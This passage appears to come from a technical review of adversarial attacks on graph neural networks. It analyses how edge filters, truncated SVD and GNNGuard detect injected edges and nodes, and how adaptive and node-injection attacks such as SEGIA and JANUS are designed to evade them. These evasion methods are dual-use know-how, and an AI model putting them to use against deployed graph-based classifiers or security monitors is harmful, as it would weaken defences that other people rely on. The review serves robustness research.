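Random injection is the easiest attack for a filter to detect because it adds edges without regard to whether they join similar nodes, join nodes that share neighbours, or fit the graph's large patterns. A filter that misses these edges is unlikely to detect a planned attack. But true edges can look implausible too, and each one the filter deletes is a false alarm.

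### How many neighbours a random pair shares

The average overlap of a random pair follows from the degrees alone. Node k is a common neighbour of exactly those pairs that consist of two of its own neighbours. If it has dₖ neighbours, there are dₖ(dₖ − 1)/2 such pairs. Adding these up over all nodes counts each common neighbour of each pair once, and dividing by the number of pairs in the graph, n(n − 1)/2, gives the average:

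$$\mathbb{E}[\text{common neighbours}]=\frac{\sum_{k} d_k(d_k-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Cora has 2,708 nodes and 5,429 edges, so its mean degree is about 4.01. If the degrees d follow a Poisson distribution, as they roughly would if the edges were placed at random, the average of d(d − 1) is the square of the mean, or about 16.1. A random pair of nodes then has an expected 16.1/2,707, or about 0.006, common neighbours. The chance of having at least one can't exceed this number, so at least 99.4% of random pairs have a neighbourhood score of 0.

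Node degrees in real citation graphs vary more than they would under a Poisson distribution, and hubs raise the average overlap between random pairs. A paper with 100 neighbours adds 9,900/(2,708 × 2,707), or about 0.0014, to that average. Ten such papers would bring it to about 0.02, and 98% of random pairs would still have no overlap.

The formula also tends to overstate the overlap of false edges, because it averages over all pairs of nodes, while an attacker can only add an edge between two unconnected nodes. In the clean ten-node graph, it gives an average of 1.33 common neighbours, although the 20 connected pairs share three each and the 25 unconnected pairs share none.

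A few random edges pass the test. If the rest of the graph is random, two nodes with degrees dᵢ and dⱼ have about dᵢdⱼ/n neighbours in common. For two hubs with 100 neighbours each in a graph the size of Cora, that comes to 3.7, and the chance that they share none is about 2.5%. A filter that deletes edges with a score of 0 would therefore almost always keep a false edge between them. A slightly higher threshold would usually delete it, since its score is about 0.02.

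Random edges within a community can also survive the filter. Suppose the graph consists of 27 communities of about 100 papers, and each paper has ten neighbours, all in its own community. Two unconnected papers in the same community then share one neighbour on average, and have a 63% chance of sharing at least one. About nine of 271 random edges would fall within a community, and about six of those would pass the filter. These six would probably do little harm. Zhu and colleagues proved that a new neighbour in a homophilic graph misleads the model only if it belongs to a different class, and members of a community usually share a class.

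### Precision when the filter catches nearly everything

An attacker with a 5% budget adds 271 edges to Cora. A filter that deletes every edge with a neighbourhood score of 0 would catch about 269 of them, a recall above 99%.

The filter's precision depends on how many true edges also lack a common neighbour. If the share were 30%, which is an assumed figure and not a measured one, the filter would delete about 1,629 true edges along with the 269 false ones, for a precision of about 14%. It would remove a third of the attacked graph's edges, although less than 5% of the graph's edges are false.

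In general, if the attacker adds a share b of the original number of edges, and the filter deletes a share ρ of the false edges and f of the true ones, then

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\rho\,b}{\rho\,b+f}$$

With perfect recall (ρ = 1), this gives the following values:

| Edges injected, as a share of true edges | 10% of true edges score 0 | 30% score 0 | 50% score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 3% | 2% |
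| 5% | 33% | 14% | 9% |
| 25% | 71% | 45% | 33% |

These figures already assume that the filter finds every false edge, so better detection can't raise them. At a budget of 5%, fewer than 5% of true edges would have to fail the test for most deletions to be correct. The number of false alarms also stays about the same however small the attack is, and the filter would still delete 1,629 true edges from an unattacked graph.

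The low degrees of many nodes in real graphs suggest that false alarms are common. *GUARD* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports that 36% of the nodes in the main component of Cora have at most two neighbours, as do 63% of those in PubMed. An edge to a node with only one neighbour can't be part of a triangle, and the edges of a node with two neighbours are part of one only if those neighbours are connected. The share of true edges with a score of 0 could therefore be higher on PubMed than on Cora, although the degrees alone don't determine it.

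### Random pairs of papers and the words they share

The same counting works for features if words take the place of neighbours. If c_w papers contain word w, a random pair of papers shares this many words on average:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{common words}]=\frac{\sum_{w} c_w(c_w-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

Suppose every paper in Cora contained 20 of the 1,433 words and all words were equally common. A random pair would share about 0.27 words on average. Roughly 76% of pairs would share none, 21% exactly one and 3% two or more. So a filter that deletes only edges with a feature score of 0 would miss about a quarter of random edges, compared with under 1% for the neighbourhood test. In practice it would miss more, because some words are much more common than others, which raises the average number of words a random pair shares.

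For two papers with 20 words each, one shared word gives a score of 0.026 and two give 0.053. A threshold of 0.05 would therefore require a second shared word, which should cut the proportion of random edges that survive from a quarter to about 3%.

*PEANUT* (Kohli and Sikdar, 2026) adds new nodes after the model has trained and connects them to existing nodes with weights chosen to change the model's output as much as possible. This attack isn't random, but to test the feature filter on Cora, Kohli and Sikdar copied the features of randomly chosen papers onto the new nodes, so the connected pairs are random with respect to their words. The model was SGC, a GCN without the nonlinear steps.

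When the new nodes numbered 5% of the originals, the attack lowered accuracy by 7.1 percentage points with a threshold of 0.01, but by only 0.4 points with a threshold of 0.05. With 10% new nodes, the losses were 37.8 and 3.7 points. This is roughly what would be expected from the word counts, since the lower threshold keeps every edge between nodes with one word in common, and with 10% new nodes those edges were enough to do serious damage.

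The cosine cut-off in GNNGuard's published code also requires such papers to share at least two words, so it should remove most random edges in the first layer.

### How random edges spread over the spectrum

The squares of all the singular values of A add up to the number of 1s in the matrix, so every added edge raises the sum by 2, wherever the attacker puts it. The attacker can control whether the increase goes into a few large singular values or many small ones.

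If 271 false edges all meet at one node, they form a star whose two non-zero singular values are both √271, or about 16.5. If they instead join random pairs of Cora's 2,708 nodes, about two thirds of them share no endpoint with another false edge, and each of these contributes two singular values of 1. The largest singular value of the randomly injected edges can't exceed the largest number of them at any one node, which is usually three, so random injection adds many small patterns and no large one.

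Whether this leaves the leading patterns intact depends on the gap between the singular values a filter keeps and those it discards. By the Davis–Kahan theorem, a standard result about symmetric matrices, the space of leading patterns tilts only slightly if the largest singular value of the injected edges is small compared with the gap σᵣ − σᵣ₊₁. The clean ten-node graph has singular values of 4, 4 and then eight values of 1. At rank 2 the gap is 3 and the edge u–v has a singular value of 1, so the two leading patterns tilt but are not replaced. At rank 3 the gap is 0, which is why one false edge was able to take over the third pattern.

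The singular values of a real graph usually decline smoothly after the first few, so the gap between consecutive values at rank 10 or 50 may be small. Random edges should then barely affect the largest patterns, but they could mix the patterns just above the cut-off with those just below it.

A random edge between two unrelated, ordinary nodes gets almost no support from the leading patterns, so its residual is close to 1. But many true edges have large residuals too. For any graph, the average low-rank value of its existing edges is

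$$\frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}(A_r)_{ij}=\frac{\sum_{k\le r}\sigma_k^2}{\sum_{k}\sigma_k^2}$$

where m is the number of edges. In the clean ten-node graph, two patterns account for 32 of the total of 40, and every true edge has a value of 0.8. If the kept patterns of a larger graph accounted for only 20% of the total, the average edge would have a value of 0.2 and a residual of 0.8. Edges in dense communities would lie well below that residual and many others would lie above it, close to the random ones. Raising the rank reduces these false alarms, but it also gives false edges more patterns to fit.

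The low-rank test misses random edges in the same places as the overlap test, between well-connected nodes. A low-rank approximation that captures only node degrees gives nodes i and j a value of about dᵢdⱼ/2m, where d is a node's degree and m is the number of edges in the graph. On Cora that is 0.0015 for two papers with four neighbours each, but 0.92 for two hubs with 100 each, so a false edge between the hubs would look almost certain to be real. It would do little damage, since its weight in a GCN is only about 0.01.

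Within a community, the leading patterns mostly capture how densely the members are connected. If a tenth of the possible edges exist, each pair gets a value of about 0.1, whether or not that pair is connected. A threshold low enough to keep the community's true edges therefore also keeps its false ones.

This analysis holds only if the injected edges are few and scattered. In another of Kohli and Sikdar's tests on Cora, adding 5% more nodes with random edge weights lowered the accuracy of an undefended SGC by 33.3 points, compared with 41.6 for the attack with carefully chosen weights. These tests limit the sum of the squared weights, so one edge of weight 1 uses as much of the budget as a hundred edges of weight 0.1, whose weights add up to 10. A dense set of small random weights therefore has far more total influence than ordinary edges with the same budget.

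Their chosen weights also all follow a single pattern. By their formula, at 5% on Cora, this pattern has a singular value of about 25 before they set the negative weights to zero, while the scattered edges have at most about three. Truncation is unlikely to remove a pattern that large. Under this attack, accuracy fell by 34.9 points with a truncated SVD of rank 20 and by 35.3 points with rank 200.

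### Accuracy after random changes

Jia, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Kernel-Complexity Edge Sanitization for Training-Free Defense against Structural Graph Attacks*, compared existing defences on clean graphs and after random changes to 25% of the edges. Their random attack both adds and deletes edges before training, and no filter can restore the deleted ones. The table shows accuracy in per cent. Jia and colleagues mark GCN-Jaccard and GNNGuard as inapplicable to Polblogs, which has no node features.

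| Graph | GCN, no defence | GCN-SVD | GCN-Jaccard | GNNGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polblogs, clean | 95.7 | 94.7 | – | – |
| Polblogs, random | 81.3 | 88.3 | – | – |
| Cora, clean | 83.7 | 78.2 | 82.7 | 78.9 |
| Cora, random | 77.6 | 78.9 | 77.4 | 77.1 |
| Citeseer, clean | 72.5 | 69.6 | 73.0 | 71.0 |
| Citeseer, random | 70.4 | 67.6 | 71.2 | 72.7 |
| Pubmed, clean | 85.7 | 84.5 | 86.2 | 84.5 |
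| Pubmed, random | 84.1 | 82.6 | 84.3 | 83.9 |
| Flickr, clean | 56.2 | 60.5 | 74.0 | 74.3 |
| Flickr, random | 62.8 | 76.5 | 74.8 | 74.9 |

On the three citation graphs, the random changes lowered the accuracy of an undefended GCN by between 1.6 and 6.1 points. Metattack, with the same budget, cut its accuracy on Cora from 83.7% to 53.1%. A defence against random changes can therefore recover little accuracy, and the harm it does can easily exceed that gain.

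GCN-SVD shows this most clearly. After the random changes, it scored 67.6% on Citeseer, while the GCN without a defence scored 70.4%. On Pubmed it scored 1.5 points lower than the undefended GCN. On Cora it scored 1.3 points higher, and the random changes barely lowered its score, but only because it had already lost 5.5 points on the clean graph.

The other two defences made little difference on Cora. GCN-Jaccard lost 5.3 points to the random changes, nearly as many as the undefended GCN. Some of that loss must come from deleted edges, and some may come from false edges between papers that share a few words. GNNGuard lost only 1.8 points, but it started so low that it still finished slightly behind the undefended model. Results vary by up to about a point between runs, so the smallest differences in the table mean little. This variation may also explain why some models scored slightly higher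 after the random changes than before.

The Polblogs results support filtering most clearly. The GCN had no text to use there and lost 14.4 points, about half of which GCN-SVD recovered. The graph also suits GCN-SVD because links between political blogs follow two large groups, which a few leading patterns can represent.

The Flickr results need a different explanation. On the clean graph, GCN-Jaccard was almost 18 points more accurate than an undefended GCN, although there were no injected edges to find. Random changes to the graph also raised the undefended GCN's accuracy by 6.6 points. Jia and colleagues suggest that large real graphs may contain noisy or redundant edges. If the original edges mostly mislead the classifier, deleting them helps even when there has been no attack. A defence could then appear very robust on Flickr without distinguishing injected edges from original ones.

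### Random edges as privacy noise

EdgeRefine, Ding and colleagues' method for cleaning up privacy noise with neighbourhood scores, is applied to random injection on a far larger scale. The graph's owner randomly flips entries of the adjacency matrix before a server receives it, and a smaller ε means more flips.

With this much noise, false edges create overlap between unrelated nodes. At ε = 2.5 the server receives about 283,000 edges for Cora, so the average node has about 209 neighbours instead of four. By the same formula, a random pair now has 209²/2,707, or about 16, common neighbours, with a standard deviation of about 4. If the endpoints of a true edge had three common neighbours in the original graph, they would share 18 or 19 on average in the noisy one. That is well within the normal range for unrelated nodes, so the test is now very weak, although it separated nearly all random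 edges at a budget of 5%.

At ε = 0.5 the owner flips about 38% of the entries in the adjacency matrix, which adds about 1.38 million false edges and leaves only about 3,300 true ones. Yet Ding and colleagues report that a GCN trained on the cleaned graph scores about 72% to 73% at every noise level from ε = 0.5 to ε = 3.5. If the method depended on recognising true edges, its accuracy should fall sharply as the noise increases.

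At ε = 0.5, Ding and colleagues' estimates of how likely each edge in Cora is to be real have a mean absolute error of 0.378 and a mean squared error of 0.144. Giving every pair of nodes the same probability, equal to the share of flipped entries, would produce errors of 0.378 and 0.143. The neighbourhood scores therefore add almost nothing at this noise level. Ding and colleagues conclude that classification does not depend strongly on how accurate the estimates are.

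They also varied the number of edges the method keeps, with ε fixed at 2. The table gives the percentage accuracy of three GNNs on Cora. GAT learns how much weight to give each neighbour, and GIN adds up the neighbours' vectors without averaging.

| Edges kept, as a share of the original number | GCN | GAT | GIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 71.1 | 75.0 | 67.4 |
| 1% | 71.8 | 75.1 | 70.4 |
| 5% | 71.6 | 74.8 | 69.4 |
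| 10% | 70.0 | 71.6 | 63.4 |
| 30% | 70.7 | 67.6 | 59.5 |
| 50% | 67.8 | 66.5 | 56.2 |

The lowest setting keeps only 26 edges among Cora's 2,708 papers. Accuracy mostly fell as more edges were kept. It should have risen if the top-ranked edges were mostly true, because Cora's true edges are good evidence of a paper's class. On DBLP, a graph of research papers and authors, the best results came from keeping 5% or 10%, though the differences were small.

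Ding and colleagues found that the full method performed much better than a version with neither the Jaccard estimates nor the edge selection. But they removed both parts together, so the comparison can't show whether the advantage comes from ranking the edges or from discarding nearly all of them. Testing a version that keeps the same number of edges, chosen at random, would separate the two effects.

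### What the filters cost on a clean graph

False alarms have a price even when no attack takes place. Three studies measured it on Cora for the feature filter and for truncated SVD:

| Study and model | No defence | Feature filter | Truncated SVD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli and Sikdar, SGC | 86.9 | 86.1 (threshold 0.01), 83.5 (threshold 0.05) | 75.8 (rank 20), 83.7 (rank 200) |
| Li and colleagues, GCN | 82.7 | 81.6 (threshold 0.01) | 77.8 (rank 50) |
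| Li and colleagues, SGC | 83.1 | 82.5 (threshold 0.01) | 77.6 (rank 50) |
| Jia and colleagues, GCN | 83.7 | 82.7 | 78.2 |

The studies split the data differently, so the differences within a row matter more than those between rows. A feature filter with a low threshold loses about one point. Kohli and Sikdar found that a stricter threshold of 0.05, which stopped most of the damage in their attack, loses 3.4 points. A defender would choose the higher threshold if they expected many new edges between random papers, and the lower one if they expected no attack.

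Truncated SVD lowers accuracy more at the ranks that researchers usually choose. The loss was 11.1 points at rank 20, about five at rank 50 and 3.2 at rank 200. Deng and colleagues likewise found that truncated SVD reduced a GCN's accuracy on Cora from 81.4% to 73.9% before any attack. These figures are for GCN-SVD, which replaces the whole matrix, so they combine the loss of true edges with the effect of giving small weights to pairs that were never connected. A filter that used the residuals only to delete edges could change accuracy by a different amount.

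In *GUARD*, Li and colleagues propose protecting a node by removing its edges to a blacklist of nodes that attackers are likely to use. The older tests in *GUARD* also include a control, a random blacklist of 200 of the 2,485 nodes in Cora's main component, which would remove about 8% of a typical node's edges. On the clean graph, a GCN scored 82.7% with and without the random blacklist, and SGC fell from 83.1% to 82.6%. So a model can lose a modest share of true edges with almost no effect on accuracy, provided the losses are spread evenly.

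A filter's false alarms are unevenly distributed. The neighbourhood test disproportionately flags the edges of nodes with few neighbours, which have the least evidence for classification. Losing six of 20 citations has little effect on how a paper is classified, but a paper with a single citation may lose its only link to the rest of the graph. Average accuracy can hide this harm, because well-connected papers may be classified at least as accurately as before.

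On PubMed, Li and colleagues' GCN scored 84.2% both with and without the feature filter. The filter may have deleted few edges, or the edges it deleted may have contributed little. They could not run it on two larger graphs, arXiv and Reddit, because those have continuous features. Truncated SVD ran out of memory on all three graphs.

### When true neighbours are different

Heterophily causes false alarms because a filter can mistake true edges between different classes for injected ones. On Cora, which has a homophily score of 0.80, an ideal filter that knows every node's class and deletes all edges between different classes would delete about 20% of the true edges. If the seven classes were equally large, it would also delete about six in seven randomly injected edges. If the number of injected edges were 5% of the number of true edges, the filter's precision would be about 18%.

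Chameleon has five classes and a homophily score of only 0.23, so the same filter would delete 77% of the true edges, and its precision would fall to about 5%. A better substitute for class labels can't solve this problem, because the filter in the example already uses the actual labels.

These false alarms are far more harmful in the heterophilic graph. In a homophilic graph, a true edge between classes is usually misleading, so deleting it may even help the model. But a model can learn from a heterophilic graph which classes tend to connect, and deleting those edges removes that information.

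Deng and colleagues measured accuracy on two heterophilic graphs before any attack, using GPRGNN, which adapts to heterophily. The table shows the percentage of all test nodes classified correctly.

| Graph | No defence | Truncated SVD | Pro-GNN | GNNGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon | 61.4 | 47.3 | 48.4 | 58.0 |
| Squirrel | 39.5 | 31.4 | 31.6 | 37.5 |

All three defences made the model worse. Truncated SVD lowered its score on Chameleon by 14.1 points, while Metattack with a 20% budget lowered the undefended model's score by 8.2 points.

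Deng and colleagues blame Pro-GNN's losses on its assumption of homophily. They argue that GNNGuard does poorly because attacks distort the counts of small patterns that its heterophilic version relies on. This can't explain its loss on the clean graphs, which weren't attacked. More likely, the counts are a poor guide to which neighbours are useful on these graphs, unlike on the synthetic graphs in GNNGuard's original tests.

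### Bridges

A bridge is an edge that provides the only path between two parts of a graph. It can't belong to a triangle, because the other two sides would provide a second path. Its neighbourhood score is therefore always 0, so a filter that deletes every edge with that score deletes every bridge. In a graph without cycles, such as a family tree or a record of who recruited whom, every edge is a bridge.

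Many real edges that are not strictly bridges have the same problem. A biologist may cite a statistics paper that none of her colleagues cite, or two school friends may have no friends in common as adults. Such edges often connect different communities, so the leading patterns also give them little support. A citation between fields that use different words can fail the feature test as well.

Losing one of these edges may not matter much for node classification, particularly if it joins two different classes. The loss is more serious when a small, isolated group has few labelled members and the bridge connects it to papers of the same class. It also matters when people use the cleaned graph for other purposes. For example, someone tracing how money moves between two groups of accounts would be most interested in the few payments that connect them.

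Suppose the edge u–v in the ten-node graph is a genuine citation by someone who works in both fields. The adjacency matrix is the same as after the attack, so the edge's neighbourhood score is still 0, its residual at rank 2 is 0.69 and the cosine of its spectral vectors is 0.31. No threshold or better calculation on that matrix can distinguish the genuine citation from an injected one. The defender would need other information, such as the text of the two papers or a reliable record of when the citation first appeared.

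## Targeted injection by an attacker who plans for the filter

Most of the targeted attacks described so far were not designed to evade the filter. An attacker who expects a filter can use the whole budget on edges that will pass it, so the filter's value depends on how much harm those edges can do.

### Seven defences under adaptive attack

Mujkanovic and colleagues measured this by building a separate attack for each defence. They sorted 49 published defences into categories and, before running any experiments, chose seven, usually the most cited in each category. Three, GCN-Jaccard, GCN-SVD and GNNGuard, score edges in the ways discussed here. A fourth, Pro-GNN, learns a new graph during training. The other three leave more of the graph in place. GRAND trains on randomly altered copies of the features, RGCN represents each node by a probability distribution, and Soft-Median-GDC replaces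 the weighted sum over neighbours with something closer to a median, which a few odd neighbours have little effect on.

The experiments used Citeseer and a graph labelled Cora-ML, although its node count of 2,485 matches the main part of Cora. The attacks included poisoning and evasion, and targeted either the whole test set or one node at a time. The budget was up to 15% of all edges for the whole test set and up to twice the target's degree for a single node. Each split of the data had 120 single-node targets, with between one and 25 neighbours each. The attacker knew everything about the model, the data and the defence, and had no constraint except the budget.

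For comparison, they also ran non-adaptive attacks, choosing the changes on an ordinary GCN and then applying them to the defended model. They tuned most of the defences, and the ordinary GCN, to be more robust at the same clean accuracy. This gave the defences a better chance than their original settings would have.

To summarise results across many budgets in one number, they plotted accuracy against the budget and measured the area between this curve and the accuracy of a model that uses only the node features. They stopped where the two lines met, since beyond that point a defender would do better without the graph. For single targets, they plotted the share of targets still classified correctly and used the area under that curve.

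On average, these areas were 40% smaller under adaptive attacks than under non-adaptive ones, and the drop was statistically significant in 85% of cases. Mujkanovic and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations overstated robustness by about this much. Almost half of the defences did worse than the undefended GCN, and most of the others made no meaningful difference. GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC kept an advantage in some settings, and neither deletes edges because they join dissimilar nodes.

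An attack gives only an upper bound on a model's robustness, because a better attack might lower the figures further. Researchers have also had years of practice at attacking the ordinary GCN, so the comparison may make the defences look better than they are. The results come mainly from two small citation graphs, and the ranking of the defences differed between them.

The tests on single nodes also qualify the earlier finding that well-connected nodes are hard to attack. With a budget equal to the target's degree, the attacks succeeded about as often on nodes with five neighbours as on nodes with one. Well-connected nodes are therefore safer only if the attacker's edge budget doesn't increase with the target's degree.

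### Why plausible edges can still do harm

GCN-Jaccard was the easiest of the filters to defeat. The first working attack took about half an hour to develop and did little more than avoid edges that the filter would delete. The filter led the attacker to choose edges with feature scores above 0, but the successful ones still joined nodes of different classes as often as the edges used against an undefended GCN.

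This is probably because about 24% of random pairs of papers in Cora would share at least one word, according to the rough word count in the previous section. In a graph of 2,485 papers and seven equal classes, an attacker could connect a target to about 2,130 papers from other classes, and roughly 510 of those edges would pass the filter. If the attacker ranks all 2,130 possible edges by harm, and passing the filter is unrelated to harm, the fifth edge that passes would be about 21st in the ranking, within the most harmful 1%.

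A threshold of 0.05, which requires a second shared word, would let through only about 3% of the papers. The fifth edge to pass would rank about 165th by harm, just inside the top 8%. How much this weakens the attack depends on how quickly harm falls down the ranking and whether the most harmful papers tend to share the fewest words with the target. In Kohli and Sikdar's PEANUT tests, this threshold stopped most of the damage, but their attack didn't select pairs for shared words.

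Mujkanovic and colleagues found the same weakness on arXiv, a much larger graph of about 169,000 papers. Its features are continuous, so they filtered edges by cosine similarity instead. This filter gave some protection against a non-adaptive attack, but under an adaptive attack it did slightly worse than no filter. They ran the adaptive test with only one random seed. The attack examined a million possible edges at a time, out of some 14 billion, so the attacker doesn't need to search every pair to find harmful edges that pass the filter.

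GCN-SVD took longer to break, about three days, but failed more completely. The budgets for the headline results on Cora-ML were 5% of the edges (about 253) for evasion and 2.5% (about 127) for poisoning. GCN-SVD's accuracy fell to 24% in one setting and 9% in the other, while random guessing among seven equally common classes would score 14%. Entezari and colleagues' own low-rank attack on this defence did less damage, even though it could change matrix entries by fractional amounts.

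Nettack does badly against GCN-SVD because it uses much of its budget on edges that truncation removes. The edges that succeeded in adaptive attacks joined nodes of very high degree, because a low-rank approximation almost fully preserves edges between such nodes, whether they are genuine or added by the attacker.

An edge to a hub has little weight in an ordinary GCN, which seemed to limit the harm. Truncation weakens this protection because it shrinks the true edges as well. For example, suppose a node has four true neighbours, each with four neighbours, and an attacker adds a false edge to a hub with 100 neighbours. In an ordinary GCN, the false edge has about 6% of the combined weight of the four true ones. If truncation reduces edges between ordinary nodes to a tenth of their value and leaves the false edge intact, this figure rises to 29%, because GCN-SVD adds the self-loops and normalises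 the weights only after truncating.

The adaptive attacks also contradict the observation behind GCN-SVD. At a budget of 7.5%, they strongly changed the largest singular values and changed the small ones less than attacks on an undefended GCN did. Some effective attacks on the undefended GCN changed the large values too. Entezari and colleagues consider such changes noticeable, but Mujkanovic and colleagues reply that a defender would need the clean graph, or at least its typical singular values, to notice them.

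Successful attacks on GNNGuard added edges between nodes with very similar features. These edges joined nodes of the same class more often than those added in attacks on an undefended GCN, so the filter did restrict the attacker's choice of edges. But similar words don't guarantee the same class, and two papers from adjacent fields can resemble each other more than either resembles its own neighbours.

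GNNGuard can strengthen such an edge. If a target has a cosine similarity of 0.3 with each of four true neighbours and 0.9 with a false one, the published formula gives the false neighbour a weight of 0.36 and each true one 0.12. An ordinary GCN would give the false neighbour about 1/6. The exponential step in GNNGuard's code reduces the difference, but the false neighbour still gets a third more weight than a true one before normalisation.

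Deleting edges was also unusually useful against GNNGuard, which cannot restore them. None of the seven defences used the neighbourhood Jaccard score, which an attacker can raise by concentrating edges.

### When the attacker writes the features

So far the attacker had to find existing nodes that looked similar enough. In node injection, the attacker can write a suitable description.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, compared node injection with adding edges between existing nodes. Instead of adding a false edge u–v, the attacker can create a node w, connect it to both u and v, and choose its features so that a GNN without nonlinear steps makes the same predictions as it would with the false edge. The attacker can then adjust w's features further, so in this simplified model an optimal node injection can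 do at least as much harm as an optimal attack on the edges. The comparison counts the new node as one change, although it brings two edges.

The freedom to adjust features also makes careless attacks easy to detect. Chen and colleagues proved that, under further simplifying assumptions, each step that makes w more harmful also makes it less similar to its target, or at best no more similar. A filter with a mild threshold can then remove w's edges. Their remedy is the homophily constraint, which adds a reward for resembling one's neighbours to the attacker's objective:

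$$\min_{G'}\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}(G')-\lambda\,\frac{1}{|V_{\text{atk}}|}\sum_{w\in V_{\text{atk}}}h_w,\qquad h_w=\cos\Big(X_w,\;\sum_{j\in N(w)}\frac{X_j}{\sqrt{d_j d_w}}\Big)$$

G′ is the attacked graph, and 𝓛_atk falls as the model makes more mistakes. V_atk is the set of injected nodes, and h_w measures how closely the features of node w match the combined features of its neighbours. A larger λ puts more weight on this similarity. Despite its name, the constraint is a soft penalty, so the attacker can accept some dissimilarity if the attack does enough damage.

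They tested attacks on trained models that had not seen the test nodes. The attacker used a separate GCN to choose the injected nodes and had no access to the defended model. The next table shows the percentage accuracy of the best of several similarity-based defences against ATDGIA, one of their attacks. The defences included a faster version of GNNGuard. The last column shows the accuracy of a model that ignores the graph.

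| Graph | No attack | Attack without the constraint | Attack with the constraint | Features only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 85.7 | 83.1 | 42.2 | 61.8 |
| Citeseer | 74.9 | 74.7 | 61.1 | 65.6 |
| Computers | 93.2 | 86.0 | 80.9 | 84.1 |
| arXiv | 70.8 | 67.0 | 45.6 | 52.5 |

The defences looked almost immune on the two smaller citation graphs when attacks were unconstrained, but under the constraint, accuracy on every graph fell below that of a model that uses no edges. The strongest defences in the study also used layer normalisation and adversarial training (training on deliberately altered inputs), and the best of them kept at least 75% accuracy on Cora under every constrained attack.

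### A single edge for each new node

*Single-Edge Node Injection Threats to GNN-Based Security Monitoring in Industrial Graph Systems* (Liang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) considers attackers who can register a fake device but connect it only once. The attack, SEGIA, gives each new node a single edge and builds its features from those of nodes near the target, rewarding similarity to the node it connects to. It chooses these features on a simplified GNN that deletes dissimilar edges, so the attacker plans for the graph that remains after filtering.

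The table shows the percentage of nodes that a model with GNNGuard misclassified. PGD and TDGIA are earlier ways of choosing the injected nodes. The second row for each shows the same attack with the homophily constraint added.

| Attack | Products | Reddit | arXiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.1 | 18.4 | 29.1 |
| PGD | 33.2 | 24.8 | 31.6 |
| PGD with the constraint | 33.5 | 52.2 | 40.7 |
| TDGIA | 39.2 | 26.3 | 32.4 |
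| TDGIA with the constraint | 33.7 | 50.5 | 36.0 |
| SEGIA | 75.9 | 75.7 | 73.5 |

SEGIA succeeded on all three graphs. The homophily constraint helped a lot on Reddit and less on arXiv. On Products, it made no difference to PGD and weakened TDGIA. The constraint's benefit was much more consistent in Chen and colleagues' own experiments.

The attack injected about a fifth as many nodes as the graph already had, each with one edge. On Products, that meant adding 2,099 nodes to a graph of 10,494. The new edges amounted to only about 5% of the original edges on Products and 1% on arXiv, so whether the attack seems large depends on whether the defender limits added nodes or added edges.

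SEGIA was far less effective on dense graphs. With GNNGuard, the misclassification rate was 8.4% on Amazon-Computers and 6.3% on Amazon-Photo, which have more than 30 edges per node. Liang and colleagues say this is because a single new edge is a small part of a large neighbourhood. They give no rates for these graphs without an attack, so some of these errors may not be due to the attack.

The SEGIA paper reports tests against GNNGuard and adversarial training, but not against a structural filter. A filter that deletes every edge with a neighbourhood score of 0 would cut off every injected node. A low-rank test should detect most of them too. When a new node's only neighbour is v, the edge's truncated value is v's support for itself, P_vv, which is close to 0 unless v is a hub or similar. But both tests would also cut off nearly all legitimate new nodes with only one edge.

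### New nodes that fit in

An attacker who can add more edges per node can also pass the structural tests. In *Query-Based and Unnoticeable Graph Injection Attack from Neighborhood Perspective*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) connect each new node to its target and to some of the target's neighbours, so that the new node and the target share neighbours.

Suppose the attacker adds a node w to the clean ten-node graph and connects it to u, a1 and a2. Each of w's three edges has a neighbourhood score of 0.33, below the 0.5 minimum among group A's true edges. If w instead connects to all five members of the group, all 15 edges in the group score 0.67 and w has the same position in the graph as the other members, so no structural score can single it out. The attacker can do this because w needs only misleading features, not edges to group B.

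Liu and colleagues copy the target's features into the injected node and change only a fixed number of entries, guided by repeated queries to the model under attack, so the node resembles its target. They designed the method partly because they thought the homophily constraint weakens attacks on undefended models too much in order to pass filters. Chen and colleagues also found that a larger λ slightly weakened their attacks on an ordinary GCN, although the constraint increased the average damage across all the models they tested in nearly all cases.

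Liang and colleagues compared this copying attack with SEGIA on three undefended GNNs. When the injected nodes made up 1% of Cora, average accuracy was 0.956 under the copying attack and 0.877 under SEGIA. At 5%, the figures were 0.815 and 0.818. Ordinary accuracy on Cora is well below 0.95, so these numbers are probably relative to accuracy before the attack. The copying attack needed more nodes than SEGIA to have an effect, but the comparison didn't test how well it evades a filter.

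Zhang, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *JANUS*, train a generator that produces the features and edges of new nodes. It gets a reward when the attacked model makes mistakes, and penalties when a new node's features are far from those of real nodes nearby or when a second network can distinguish the altered graph from a genuine one. The generator also favours edges to the target's neighbours, because these form triangles.

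Against GNNGuard, JANUS produced misclassification rates of 60.4% on Citeseer and 93.2% on Products. Zhang and colleagues do not report GNNGuard's rates without an attack, but Liang and colleagues measured 20.1% on a version of Products with the same number of nodes. The budgets were also very large. On Citeseer, JANUS added 1,000 nodes with two edges each, or 2,000 edges, to a graph that started with 4,732 edges.

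The gap between these two studies is a reason to distrust small differences between attacks. Zhang and colleagues report a misclassification rate of 90.9% for TDGIA with the homophily constraint against GNNGuard on Products, while Liang and colleagues report 33.7%. Both list 2,099 injected nodes for this graph. The JANUS experiments allowed seven edges per node, which may be more than the other study allowed, but that is unlikely to be the only difference.

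It is also unclear how much JANUS gains specifically from passing the filter. On Citeseer, removing all its measures for blending in lowered its success rate from 56.7% to 39.2% under GNNGuard. Without any defence, the same change lowered it more, from 66.9% to 43.2%. These measures seem to help the generator find better attacks whether or not a filter is present.

### What the attacker has to know

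Mujkanovic and colleagues accept that few real attackers know as much as an adaptive attack assumes, and say that non-adaptive attacks therefore remain relevant to security. Their results also show that knowing the defence helps an attacker. Many of the defences they tested held up against ordinary Nettack. When they applied each attack on the whole test set to every model, the attack built for a given model was the most damaging in 15 of 16 cases. GCN-SVD would have seemed partly robust if they had tested it only on the graphs made to attack other defences.

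The node injection attacks require much less knowledge. Chen and colleagues' attacker doesn't know the defended model's architecture or parameters, and only has to guess that the defender compares features. That is an easy guess, since GCN-Jaccard and GNNGuard are standard defences. If the guess is wrong and the GCN is undefended, the constraint only slightly reduces the damage.

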